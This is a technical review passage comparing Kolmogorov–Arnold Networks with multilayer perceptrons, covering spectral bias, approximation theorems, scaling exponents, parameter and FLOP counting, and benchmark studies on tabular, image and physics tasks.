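Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the slow variations in a function before the fast ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Poor conditioning helps explain it, because the fast variations lie in directions where training makes little progress.

Wang and colleagues prove that a single KAN layer largely avoids the problem. For a layer with d inputs, the condition number is at most a constant times d, however fine the grid, excluding a few directions in which the parameters change but the function does not. These directions exist because, when two edge functions feed the same node, raising one by a constant and lowering the other by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged. The theorem does not cover deeper KANs, so Wang and colleagues tested those by experiment.

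In one experiment, the networks had to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. KANs with enough depth and a fine enough grid learned nearly all the frequencies at the same time within 8,000 steps, while large ReLU MLPs still had trouble with the higher frequencies after 80,000. KANs also did better than MLPs on a differential equation whose solution oscillates rapidly.

KANs fitted rough random functions better than MLPs did, but smooth ones worse. They also overfitted the most complicated functions, though ten times as much data reduced the problem. Spectral bias can keep a network from fitting noise, so having less of it helps mainly when the data are clean and the fast variations are real. Whether KANs have less of it may also depend on the kind of data. According to *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the bias returns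 in forecasting, where successive values tend to be similar.

### Why equal expressive power does not settle the claims

The equivalence theorems allow the converted network to be larger than the original and don't cover training, so they don't establish which network will be more accurate at a given size. Qiu and colleagues fitted special functions from physics and mathematics with KANs and PowerMLPs of about 25 parameters each. The PowerMLP was more accurate on a Bessel function of the first kind, with an RMSE of 0.04 against 0.77 for the KAN, while the KAN was more accurate on one of the spherical harmonics, with 0.00006 against 0.0005. Both results are compatible with the theorem that the two architectures represent the same functions on a bounded box.

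Schoots and colleagues write that users can train a ReLU network, translate it into a KAN and benefit from "the enhanced interpretability of the KAN", but this benefit does not follow from their construction. After the first layer, every edge function in the translated network is a multiple of ReLU, apart from an added constant. Its plot is flat up to zero and then has a slope equal to the original weight. A weight of 0.37 is no easier to interpret as a slope than as a number. Since every ReLU network can be translated this way, being a KAN is not enough to make a network readable.

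The case for KANs' interpretability is stronger when the network was a KAN from the start. Each of its learned curves depends on a single node value and can take many shapes, so a plot can reveal a sine or a parabola. Converting the KAN into an MLP preserves this information, because anyone who knows which ReLUs belong to which edge can add them up and plot the curve again. An MLP trained in the usual way generally has no such groups, since each ReLU responds to its own mixture of inputs.

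Still, an MLP with the right weights can be just as readable as a KAN. Six hidden nodes that apply a squared ReLU to x + y, −(x + y), x, −x, y and −y are enough to multiply two numbers. For x = 3 and y = 2, they output 25, 0, 9, 0, 4 and 0. The product is half the sum of the first two outputs minus half the sum of the other four, or (25 − 13)/2 = 6. This uses the same identity that Liu and colleagues found in their KAN. The equivalence theorems don't show whether training and pruning an MLP would produce these six nodes.

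## Approximation theorems and measured scaling exponents

Liu and colleagues claim that KANs gain accuracy faster than MLPs as the networks grow, a question that the conversions between the two do not settle. They base this claim on an approximation theorem and on measurements with functions whose formulas they knew in advance.

### The theorem and its proof

Let f be a function on the unit cube, and suppose that some KAN computes f exactly with edge functions that all have k + 1 continuous derivatives. Liu and colleagues prove that there is then a constant C such that, for every grid size G, some KAN $f_G$ of the same shape with splines of order k satisfies

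$$\max_x |f(x)-f_G(x)| \le C\,G^{-(k+1)}.$$

The constant C depends on f and on the representation, but not on G. If the derivatives of $f_G$ up to order m must also approximate those of f, the exponent falls from k + 1 to k + 1 − m.

The proof starts from a classical result about approximating functions of one variable. On an interval of width 1/G, a polynomial of degree k can approximate a smooth function to within a constant times $(1/G)^{k+1}$. Splines on a grid of G such intervals achieve the same accuracy across [0,1] while joining the pieces smoothly. For cubic splines, doubling G divides the error by about 16.

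To extend this to a whole network, Liu and colleagues replace the exact layers with spline layers one at a time, starting from the output. The layers before each new spline layer are still exact, so it receives the right inputs and adds only its own spline error. The layers after it are already splines, and they can enlarge that error only by a factor that depends on their steepness. This factor stays bounded as $G$ grows because the splines approximate the slopes of the exact curves as well as their values. Each replacement therefore changes the output by at most a constant times $G^{-(k+1)}$, and the total error is at most the sum of these changes.

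For example, a [2,1,1] KAN computes exp(sin(πx) + y²) by adding sin(πx) and y² and then applying the exponential. If the splines for the sine and the square are each off by at most 0.001, the hidden node is off by at most 0.002. The hidden node never exceeds 2 on the unit square, where the exponential has a slope of at most e² ≈ 7.4, so the output is off by at most about 0.015, plus the error of the last spline. Doubling G reduces all three spline errors, and therefore the output error, by a factor of about 16.

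### From grid size to scaling exponent

For a network of fixed shape, the number of parameters N is roughly proportional to G. The error can therefore fall as N⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, which gives a scaling exponent of 4 for cubic splines (k = 3). The number of inputs does not affect this exponent, because each spline has only one input.

Liu and colleagues compare this with two other theories. Sharma and Kaplan derive (k+1)/d for data with d intrinsic dimensions, since a grid with G intervals along each of d axes has $G^d$ cells. Michaud and colleagues consider formulas built from steps with at most two inputs, such as sums and products, and find (k+1)/2. For a function of four variables approximated with cubic pieces (k = 3), the three exponents are 1, 2 and 4. Reducing the error by a factor of 16 would take 16, 4 or 2 times as many parameters, respectively. With 100 variables, (k+1)/d is 0.04, and the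 same improvement would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many.

The exponent of 4 improves on 2 for the formulas that Michaud and colleagues consider, provided the one-variable steps are smooth. A KAN can build each product out of squares, so all such formulas have smooth KAN representations. But an MLP that uses cubed ReLUs can copy each spline exactly, so it also has an exponent of 4 if one counts only its non-zero parameters. If one counts the full matrices, the parameter count can grow as G², which lowers the guaranteed exponent to 2.

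MLPs had comparable guarantees before KANs existed. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, the 2026 preprint by Ni and colleagues on the curse of dimensionality, cites a 2017 result by Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio on functions that combine their d inputs two at a time in a tree. If each two-variable step has r derivatives, an MLP whose connections follow the tree needs on the order of $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r}$ units to reach an error of ε. The number of inputs affects the multiplier but not the exponent. Liu and colleagues write that KANs exploit the low-dimensional structure of such functions "while MLPs do not", but this result shows that MLPs with suitable connections can exploit it too.

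### The assumptions behind the exponent

The theorem applies only if a smooth representation exists, and not every smooth function has one. The user also needs to know the representation's shape or choose a network large enough to contain it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people know neither whether such a representation exists nor what shape it has.

The constant C can also be large. It depends partly on how sharply the edge functions bend. The Bessel function J₀(20x) has a fourth derivative 20⁴ = 160,000 times as large as that of J₀(x), so a cubic spline needs a grid 20 times finer to reach the same accuracy. C also depends on how much later layers enlarge earlier errors. In a ten-layer network where each layer can double an error in its input, an error made in the first layer could be 2⁹ = 512 times larger at the output.

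Liu and colleagues expect C to depend on the number of inputs and leave the question to future work. If it does, the network size needed can grow rapidly with the number of inputs even while the exponent stays at 4. *Layer-wise Lipschitz-Product Control for Deep Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Representations of Compositionally Structured Functions* (2026) bounds how much errors grow for functions that a finite tree of simple operations can compute. A later paper by the same author, *Stability-Constrained Approximation in Spline KANs* (2026), shows that limiting the slope of each edge is not enough in a wide layer, because if 100 edges with slope 1 meet at one node, that node can change 100 times as fast as any of its inputs.

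### Grid extension

Liu and colleagues test the exponent with grid extension, their term for refining the grid during training by fitting a finer spline to each current curve. If the new grid contains all the old grid points, as when G goes from 5 to 10, the finer spline can reproduce the old curve exactly. Training then continues from there instead of starting from scratch. MLPs have no direct counterpart, and researchers usually train MLPs of different sizes independently.

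The training error typically drops suddenly after each grid refinement and then plateaus. In one of the tests, refinement stopped working at G = 1,000, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a harder optimisation problem.

### The measurements on toy functions

Liu and colleagues chose five functions with smooth KAN representations that they knew in advance:

| Function | KAN shape | 4/d |
|---|---|---|
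| J₀(20x) | [1,1] | 4 |
| exp(sin(πx) + y²) | [2,1,1] | 2 |
| xy | [2,2,1] | 2 |
| exp of the mean of sin²(πxᵢ/2) over 100 variables | [100,1,1] | 0.04 |
| exp(½[sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²))]) | [4,4,2,1] | 1 |

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" increased G from 3 to 1,000 in nine stages of 200 steps each, using LBFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the error from recent gradients. MLPs of various widths and depths were trained for the same 1,800 steps. The KANs came close to the predicted exponent of 4, while the MLPs had difficulty reaching even 4/d and soon stopped improving. Knowing the right shape for the KAN mattered. On the last function, a two-layer [4,9,1] KAN did much worse than a three-layer one.

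The product xy is a poor test of the scaling exponent because its edge functions are lines and parabolas, which cubic splines reproduce exactly on any grid. Any gradual fall in the error must therefore come from training.

When Liu and colleagues fitted exp(sin(πx) + y²) with the [2,1,1] KAN, the RMSE fell roughly as G⁻³ instead of G⁻⁴, so doubling G reduced it by a factor of about 8 instead of 16. A few test points had much larger errors than the rest, and the median error fell closer to G⁻⁴. They suspect that effects at the boundary of the domain caused the larger errors. However, the theorem bounds the largest error anywhere in the domain, so splines exist that reach the faster rate even at the boundary, but training did not produce them.

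Tests of a larger network on the same function showed how the amount of data limits the exponent. A [2,5,1] KAN has 15 edges and so about 15G parameters. Liu and colleagues conjectured that the test error would be lowest when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, which for 1,000 examples means G = 1000/15 ≈ 67. The test error turned upward near G = 50, reasonably close for a rough rule. Counting all G + 5 parameters on each edge lowers the prediction to 62. The smaller [2,1,1] KAN, with three edges, reached a lower test error and could use a finer grid before overfitting.

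*FI-KAN* (2026), which proposes KANs with fractal curves on their edges, reports a separate measurement on a smooth target built from an exponential and a sine. The mean squared error of an ordinary KAN fell with an exponent of 3.21 as G rose from 3 to 20, which is about 1.6 for the RMSE and far below 4. The hybrid fractal network had an exponent of only 0.18 because its error was already low on the coarsest grid and had little room to fall, so a steeper slope does not mean a more accurate network.

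### Whether MLPs can match KANs on the same functions

Ni and colleagues revisited four of the five functions, leaving out xy. They built spline KANs directly from the known formulas, without gradient training, and converted them into MLPs with cubed ReLUs. Each MLP computed the same function as its KAN and so had the same error, although it had more parameters, counting the full matrices. The plateaus in the original experiment therefore do not show that MLPs cannot represent these functions accurately. They may come from the training method, the activation functions or the network sizes that Liu and colleagues tried.

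Ni and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on sums of one-variable functions, each applied to a weighted sum of some of the inputs. They varied how many inputs went into each weighted sum and let the MLPs use the best of four activation functions. With 16 inputs and squares as the one-variable functions, KANs had a large advantage at moderate sizes when each function used a single input. The advantage shrank sharply when each function combined several inputs, and at the smallest sizes MLPs generally did better. At the largest size, KANs were ahead again in every 16-input case.

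A likely reason is that KANs need more parameters to compute weighted sums. To sum 16 weighted inputs, a KAN needs 16 straight-line edges, which have 128 spline coefficients at G = 5 and k = 3, while an MLP needs 16 weights. The extra coefficients are useful only on edges whose functions are nonlinear.

### Rates for general smooth functions

Without the assumption of a smooth KAN representation, the exponent again depends on the number of inputs. For functions with s derivatives and d inputs, Wang and colleagues prove that very deep KANs can reach an exponent of 2s/d, compared with s/d for classical methods. Their proof converts MLPs that already reach this rate into KANs, so it shows no advantage for KANs over MLPs. The rate also requires parameters with more and more digits, which makes it, in their words, "not practically realizable".

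Ni and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of parameters a KAN needs. They place a grid of small, non-overlapping bumps in the cube, each of which can be present or absent. A network that approximates every smooth function must be able to produce every pattern of bumps. An MLP can do this for a number of bumps that grows at most as the square of its parameter count. Converting a KAN to an MLP at most squares the parameter count, up to a constant factor. The KAN's parameter count must therefore grow at least as the fourth root of the number of bumps, and the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

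This proves that KANs do not escape the curse of dimensionality in general, but the bound is too weak to guide the choice of network size. Two bumps along each of 20 axes make about a million bumps in total, and the bound is the fourth root of that, 32, times an unspecified constant. MLPs face a similar limit. The proof omits the SiLU term of the original KAN.

Kratsios and Furuya study how many noise-free examples a KAN with skip connections needs to learn functions in Besov spaces, which classify functions by smoothness, including fractional degrees. Their upper bound on the number of examples grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-(2+d/s)}$, where ε is the permitted gap between training and test error, d is the number of inputs and s is the smoothness. With ten inputs and s = 2, halving ε multiplies the bound by about 2⁷ = 128. They call the estimate "dimension-free", but the exponent stays small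 as d grows only if the functions also become smoother. The bound covers one architecture, so it does not show whether KANs need fewer examples than MLPs.

### Learning from noisy data

Liu, Chatzi and Lai analyse what a two-layer KAN can learn from n noisy examples, whereas Liu and colleagues' theorem does not involve data. If the target has a KAN representation whose edge functions have r derivatives, the mean squared error falls as $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$ ($n^{-0.8}$ for r = 2), up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can achieve a better exponent on every function in this class. The best number of grid points grows as $n^{1/(2r+1)}$, so for r = 2 it doubles when there is 32 times as much data.

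Their experiments directly test how fast splines approximate a single curve, on which all these results depend. With cubic splines and curves that had 1, 2 or 3 derivatives, the approximation error fell with exponents of 1.09, 1.96 and 2.88. An exponent of 4 is therefore possible only if the edge functions are smooth enough, and using cubic pieces does not raise the exponent for a rougher curve.

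They also compared KANs with a ReLU MLP on noisy data, using targets with r = 2. Each KAN had the same structure as its target. The slopes in this table show how the mean squared error changed with the number of examples:

| Target | KAN slope | MLP slope | MLP error divided by KAN error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sine of a sum, five inputs | −0.86 | −0.95 | 123 |
| A single curve, one input | −0.87 | −0.77 | 1.4 |
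| A sine of a product, two inputs | −0.85 | −0.68 | 4.1 |

Neither network had consistently steeper slopes, though the KANs were always more accurate. Liu, Chatzi and Lai attribute the factor of 123 to the KAN being given the additive form of the target, which the MLP had to learn. Existing theory gives suitable deep ReLU networks the same exponent on functions of this kind, so this work finds that KANs have a smaller error, but not one that declines faster.

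The same paper examines whether a KAN's edge functions are unique, which bears directly on interpretability. A KAN can converge to the right function without its edge functions converging, because different edge functions can produce the same output. Doubling the height of every curve entering a hidden node and stretching the next curve to twice its width leaves the output unchanged. So does flipping the incoming curves' signs and mirroring the next curve, which turns rising curves into falling ones. If two hidden nodes pass their values on linearly, a curve can be split between them in any proportion. For a single hidden node with at least two active inputs, Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that the curves are unique up to a sign if the outer function is strictly increasing or decreasing and the scale and average height of the inner curves are fixed. They leave the case of several hidden nodes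 open.

Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, bound the gap between training and test error. Their bound depends on the total size of the coefficients and the steepness of the layers, but only logarithmically on the number of nodes. A finer grid can loosen the bound because narrower basis functions are steeper. In experiments, networks that were more complex by the measure used in the bound tended to have a larger gap. The approach extends earlier work on MLPs, in which the norms of the weight matrices measure steepness. Comparing the upper bounds for KANs and MLPs cannot show which architecture generalises better, because the actual gap may be far below either bound.

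KANs have had mixed results in tests on noisy and irregular functions. Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Functions with Noise*, found that even a little noise in the training data can make a KAN much less accurate. They tried to compensate by adding data and filtering out noise before training. In *KAN versus MLP on Irregular or Noisy Functions* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), MLPs with the same number of parameters matched or beat KANs on some types of function. The best choice of spline also varied in tests for *P1-KAN*, where cubic splines did best on a regular function of 11 or 12 variables and piecewise-linear edges did best on an irregular function of two.

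### Why the exponents do not carry over to images and language

An upper bound on approximation error guarantees that a sufficiently accurate network exists, but training may not find it, and the actual error may fall faster than the bound. A larger exponent in the KAN theorem than in a theorem about MLPs does not prove that MLPs are worse, which would require a lower bound on MLP error for the same functions. A fitted slope describes trained networks, but only for a particular target function, range of network sizes, amount of data and training method.

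Nobody has exhibited a smooth KAN representation for predicting the next word or recognising an object, so the theorem does not supply an exponent for these tasks. The theorem also describes a network that grows by refining its grids while its shape stays fixed, whereas developers of large models usually add width, depth and data. In language, the preceding text rarely determines the next word, so even a perfect model would make errors, and the total error cannot keep falling towards zero as a power of the parameter count.

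*Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) measures scaling exponents for three KAN variants on small images, varying the number of training examples rather than the number of parameters. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the test loss first stayed at the level of random guessing, then fell quickly, then more slowly. A slope fitted to the fast stretch would have overstated the benefit of more data. For the physics task of estimating magnetic parameters from images, a single power law did fit, with exponents between 1.28 and 2.59.

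## Controlled comparisons with multilayer perceptrons at equal size and equal compute

In their scaling measurements, Liu and colleagues knew which KAN shape would fit each target exactly. For most tasks nobody knows this, so it is more realistic to try a range of shapes for both KANs and multilayer perceptrons and compare the best results at each size. Liu and colleagues also ran tests of this kind, and other groups have since run them on tabular data, images, audio, text and physics problems.

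### The original comparisons

Liu and colleagues fitted 15 special functions of two variables, such as Bessel functions and elliptic integrals. They trained KANs of width 5 and MLPs of width 5 or 100, each with two to six layers, and refined the KANs' grids from G = 3 to G = 200. The best KAN of any size had a lower test error than the best MLP of any size on all 15 functions. The MLP's RMSE was typically about five times as large, but the ratio ranged from 1.15 for one of the modified Bessel functions to more than 300 for one of the Legendre functions. KANs also did better on every function when error was plotted against parameter count.

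Liu and colleagues found that the two kinds of network were comparable on average on 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. The unpruned KANs had the same width and depths as the MLPs, and their published errors are lower on 13 equations and higher on 14. When pruned KANs and those with a shape worked out by hand are included, the best KAN beats the best MLP on 18 of the 27. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Feynman equations are too simple to show an advantage, because most of them vary smoothly or in one direction, whereas special functions often oscillate. This fits the later finding that KANs learn fast variations sooner than MLPs do.

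*MLP-KAN* (2024), which proposes a hybrid of the two networks, reports a much larger gap on some of the same equations. For the gravitational force between two bodies, its KAN had an RMSE of 0.0049 and its MLP 0.014. Liu and colleagues, who used a version of the equation with the units removed, reported 0.0066 for an unpruned KAN and 0.0016 for an MLP. The two tasks may therefore differ, but the ranking changed mostly because the MLP errors differ by a factor of nine, while the KAN errors are similar.

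The preprint's main result on differential equations came from the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges. A KAN with two layers and a width of 10 was 100 times as accurate as an MLP with four layers, a width of 100 and 100 times as many parameters. Training used no examples of the solution, but penalised the networks for violating the equation at 10,000 points inside a square and for being non-zero at 800 points on its boundary. Liu and colleagues add that their KANs typically took ten times as long to train, and that the comparison might be unfair to MLPs because the true solution, sin(πx) sin(πy²), is a short formula.

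In *Singularity Formation*, a KAN also reproduced a single image more accurately than several strong baselines, both at equal width and at about equal parameter count. In this task, the network receives the two coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One baseline was an MLP with random Fourier features, which are extra sine and cosine inputs that help it learn fine detail. Refining only the KAN's first layer, from G = 10 to G = 100, improved the result significantly with little extra training time.

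### Counting parameters and operations

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, objected that existing comparisons did not give both networks the same number of parameters or FLOPs, and derived formulas for counting each. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has

$$nm(G+k+3)+m \ \text{ parameters in a KAN}\quad\text{and}\quad nm+m\ \text{ in an MLP.}$$

For G = 5 and k = 3, this gives 11 parameters per connection, one more than the original design, which has eight coefficients and two scale factors. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 connections, so a KAN layer of this size has 4,096 × 11 + 64 = 45,120 parameters and an MLP layer has 4,160.

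The gap in operations is much wider. Apart from its fixed nonlinear function, an MLP needs two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. A KAN needs

$$9k(G+1.5k)+2G-2.5k+3,$$

or 262 for the same settings. Most of these go into evaluating the basis functions. The original software builds cubic bumps out of quadratic ones and quadratic bumps out of hats, which for G = 5 means 10 hats, 9 quadratic bumps and 8 cubic ones. At nine operations each, that takes 243. Weighting and adding the eight cubic bumps takes another 15, and including the SiLU term takes 4.

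An MLP can use the saved parameters or operations to be wider. The table compares the 64-to-64 KAN layer with three square MLP layers, leaving out the cost of the fixed nonlinear functions:

| Layer | Width | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 64 | 45,120 | 1,073,152 |
| MLP of equal width | 64 | 4,160 | 8,192 |
| MLP with equal parameters | 212 | 45,156 | 89,888 |
| MLP with equal FLOPs | 732 | 536,556 | 1,071,648 |

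At equal parameters, the KAN performs about 12 times as many operations as the MLP, while at equal FLOPs the MLP has about 12 times as many parameters. Neither comparison is neutral, and the choice between them depends on whether a user is short of memory or computing time.

The figure of 262 also assumes that the software evaluates the bumps separately for each connection. If the 64 connections leaving a node shared a grid, the software could evaluate the bumps once for all of them, and the average would fall to about 23 operations per connection. Equal FLOPs also do not guarantee equal running time, because graphics processors handle some operations much faster than others.

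### A broad test across domains

Yu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs on 20 classification datasets and eight of the special functions from the original paper. MLPs did better on six of the eight general machine-learning datasets, the two nearly tied on one, and KANs did better on the other. MLPs also did better on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of the two text datasets. On the other text dataset, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, KANs seemed to be ahead at equal parameters and MLPs at equal FLOPs.

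By contrast, KANs had lower error than MLPs on seven of the eight special functions at equal parameter counts. At equal FLOPs, they were ahead on only two, behind on one and roughly level on the other five.

To find the source of KANs' remaining advantage, Yu and colleagues gave MLPs learnable B-splines as activation functions. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on every special function. They also drew level with KANs on the two machine-learning datasets where ordinary MLPs had not been ahead, but the splines hardly helped on images. Giving each connection its own spline, rather than having the connections at a node share one, made no significant difference. The gains in accuracy therefore came from the splines, and placing them on the edges added little.

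If the edge-based design does not improve accuracy, the argument for it has to be that its curves are easier to read. The test of special functions does not show whether they are, because Yu and colleagues measured only how closely each network fitted the data and did not try to recover the formulas.

Their design has weaknesses. They trained most networks for only 20 epochs (passes through the training data), which would make networks that learn slowly look worse than they are. In the classification tests, the KANs had at most 16 nodes per hidden layer, while the MLPs had up to 1,024. A [784,16,10] KAN must reduce a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit to 16 numbers. It has about 140,000 parameters at G = 5, as many as an MLP with 176 hidden nodes. A KAN with 176 hidden nodes would have about 1.5 million, so the KANs were narrow partly because they had to match the MLPs' parameter counts.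 A better test of wide KANs would make both networks larger.

Yu and colleagues also recorded the best test accuracy each network reached at any point in training, which makes both kinds of network look better than they would on new data. This probably favoured the KANs, because at each depth the researchers tried 48 combinations of width, grid size and spline order for KANs, but only 12 combinations of width and activation function for MLPs.

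However, the setup may have held KANs back on the special functions. Yu and colleagues ran their main experiments with Adam, a standard optimiser that relies on gradients alone, and with grids of at most 20 intervals, whereas Liu and colleagues had used LBFGS and refined the grids up to 200. Yu and colleagues repeated part of the study with LBFGS and found largely the same ranking, but they report this only for classification datasets. Their result on special functions therefore shows how KANs perform with ordinary training and does not refute the earlier claim of very low errors.

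Hou and colleagues reach a similar verdict in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical literature review last revised in September 2025. They conclude that KANs beat MLPs only in symbolic regression and consistently do worse in machine learning, vision and language. The evidence on tabular data is mixed, so "consistently" is too strong there.

### Tables of data

Poeta, Giobergia and colleagues (2024) reported better results for KANs in *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data*, a month before the study by Yu and colleagues. They used nine public datasets and ten network sizes. The KANs had one hidden layer of 1 to 10 nodes and the MLPs had one of 10 to 100, which made their parameter counts comparable. When each network was at its best size, KANs were more accurate on eight of the nine datasets, but on five of those the difference was about 0.2 percentage points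 or less.

Poeta and colleagues found the largest gap in classifying poker hands, where KANs reached 99.9% and MLPs 92.4%. They had made both networks ten times wider because the MLPs were doing badly. They trained the networks for only ten epochs at a single learning rate, so the MLPs may simply have learned more slowly. The KANs also used more operations in most cases.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They appear to share two datasets. In both studies, KANs did better at predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For classifying dry beans by shape, Yu and colleagues found that MLPs did better, while Poeta and colleagues found KANs ahead by 0.05 points, less than the variation between runs.

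KANs had more trouble with very small datasets. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2024) gave every node of an MLP its own version of SiLU, z/(1+e⁻ᵝᶻ), with a learned β that adjusts its shape between a straight line and a ReLU. One task was to identify which of three 3D printers had made a part, using 104 examples. The MLPs reached a median accuracy of 0.91 and the KANs 0.53, and in some runs the KANs did worse than random guessing. The gap was smaller with 569 examples from a breast cancer dataset, where MLPs with three hidden layers reached 0.976 and KANs of the same depth reached 0.947.

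These networks had only two nodes per hidden layer, but the KANs had roughly ten times as many parameters as the MLPs. The MLPs for the printer task had between 27 and 43 parameters, fewer than the roughly 73 training examples. Overfitting is therefore one plausible explanation, but so is poor training, since Pourkamali-Anaraki used 20 epochs and the same learning rate throughout. Lower spline orders usually helped on the cancer data, where the median accuracy was 0.959 for k = 2 and 0.929 for k = 5. This supports the view that flexible curves reduce accuracy when data are scarce, though it is not a comparison at equal size.

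The most recent tabular study favours KANs, but it also did not compare networks of equal size. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) trained KANs and MLPs on 12 datasets and found KANs more accurate on nine, with an average lead of 1.8 percentage points (p = 0.001). On nine of the 12 datasets, both networks had two hidden layers of 16 nodes, which gave the KANs about 16 times as many parameters. On a dataset of protein locations in yeast cells, for example, the KAN had 9,352 parameters and the MLP had 586. The researchers nevertheless describe the configurations as having equivalent parameter complexity.

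That dataset also produced the largest gap, with 48% accuracy for the KAN and 39% for the MLP. Toledo and colleagues further handicapped the MLPs by using dropout only for them. Dropout switches off random nodes during training, here a fifth of them at a time, which can prevent a large network from overfitting but can also stop a very small one from learning enough. They tuned neither network. On three datasets where each example can have several labels, the MLPs had wider layers, and the KANs had only four to five times as many parameters as the MLPs. The MLPs were more accurate on two of these datasets, and the overall difference was not significant.

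The p-value means that the lead is unlikely to come from random variation between training runs. The lead could still come from having 16 times as many parameters rather than from the architecture. The p-value is also weak evidence about other datasets, because the published statistics are consistent with a test on 60 pairs, from five runs on each of the 12 datasets. Runs on the same dataset are not independent evidence about how KANs perform on tables in general. A paired t-test on the 12 published average differences gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the study's threshold of 0.05.

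### Physics and engineering

*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what a small KAN can do after careful tuning. The study used 98 simulations of air pressure on an aircraft wing section at different speeds and wing angles, and the networks predicted the pressure at 597 points on the surface. The KAN used Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of oscillating polynomials, instead of splines. The study compared it with an MLP and a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points.

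| Network | Parameters | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 6,875 | 0.0346 | 0.0137 |
| MLP | 725,249 | 0.0311 | 0.0085 |
| Graph neural network | 299,285 | 0.0290 | 0.0065 |

The KAN came close to the MLP's accuracy with about a hundredth of the parameters, and its error levelled off after about 50 epochs, compared with 500 for the other models. Its weakest predictions included those for the shock waves that form near the speed of sound, where it smoothed out the sudden jump in pressure. It was also difficult to train. Only 312 of 2,472 randomly chosen settings led to a successful run, and the rest failed mostly because the gradients grew out of control. Even with good settings, some random starts produced very large errors, which did not happen with the MLP.

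To test whether the MLP needed to be so large, Jaraiz and colleagues shrank it to about the size of the KAN. The small MLPs performed similarly to the KAN, though typically a bit worse, and the best of them kept all 11 hidden layers. Most of the hundredfold difference in size therefore came from parameters that contributed little to the large MLP's performance. The KAN's remaining lead is uncertain, because the comparison used the same validation data that was used to select the KAN's settings, while the small MLPs started from settings chosen for a large MLP.

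*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (2026) raises the same question. It reports that KANs with a hundredth of the parameters of deep MLPs had competitive errors. Some KANs with fewer than 50 parameters also performed comparably to formulas that experts had tuned by hand. A person could realistically look at every curve in a network that small, so the finding is relevant to interpretability even if an equally small MLP would be just as accurate. The paper also notes that KANs often vary more with the choice of training data and may be harder to fit.

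Depth seems to be part of the explanation. *MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems* (2025) found that KANs outperformed MLPs in shallow networks, on tasks such as predicting how particles move. A single KAN layer can apply a complicated curve to each input, while an MLP has to build such curves from several nodes or layers. That would also explain why the small MLPs in the aerodynamic study did best when they stayed deep.

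### Why the results differ

The studies agree most when the number of inputs is very small or very large. KANs usually need fewer parameters than MLPs with standard activation functions to fit smooth or oscillating functions of a few variables, but MLPs do better on images with hundreds of pixels as separate inputs. With 784 inputs, a KAN uses its parameters on detailed curves for single pixels, and the brightness of one pixel is by itself weak evidence of which digit the image shows. Detailed curves are useful in the image-fitting task, where the network has only two inputs.

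Results on tabular data and differential equations conflict, partly because of the MLP's settings. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) tested this effect directly by having networks find the lowest-energy arrangement of skyrmions, which are stable whirls in a physical field. A KAN reached an energy 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than an MLP with tanh activations and default settings. When the MLP used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and its best learning rate, the difference shrank to less than 10⁻⁴, and which network did better depended on whether both had trained for the same number of epochs or the same number of seconds. KANs still used their parameters more efficiently at sizes between about 400 and 10,000 parameters.

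The optimiser can also change the ranking. *Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Grad-Shafranov Tokamak Equilibria* (2026) solved the equation for the magnetic field that confines plasma in a fusion reactor. It compared a KAN built from Gaussian bumps with two MLPs that had about the same number of parameters, one wider and one deeper. During initial training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the KAN learned faster and reached lower errors. After a switch to SSBroyden, a curvature-based optimiser like LBFGS, the deeper MLP satisfied the equation more accurately. The paper acknowledges that well-tuned MLPs might be both more accurate and faster, but it did not test this.

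One possible reason is that the preconditioning effect of splines matters less when the optimiser already makes a similar correction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues trained both KANs and MLPs with LBFGS, and the KANs still did better on the special functions.

The result of a comparison can depend on settings specific to KANs. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), a 2024 comparison on differential equations by Shukla and colleagues found KANs unstable and very sensitive to grid size and spline order, while modern MLPs were often more robust and less computationally demanding. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes Farea and Celebi's finding that the best type of edge function varied by equation. A KAN that loses with splines might therefore win with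 sine waves. But trying many types of edge function against a single MLP gives the KAN more chances to win, so a fair comparison also has to spend equal effort on tuning each network.

Parameter counts don't capture this effort. *Geometry-Constrained Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) makes this point when presenting its own comparison on 50 equations, which also used networks of different sizes. With three inputs, its spline KAN had 176 parameters and its MLP had 251. With four inputs, the KAN had 220 parameters and the MLP, which gained a second hidden layer, had 2,851.

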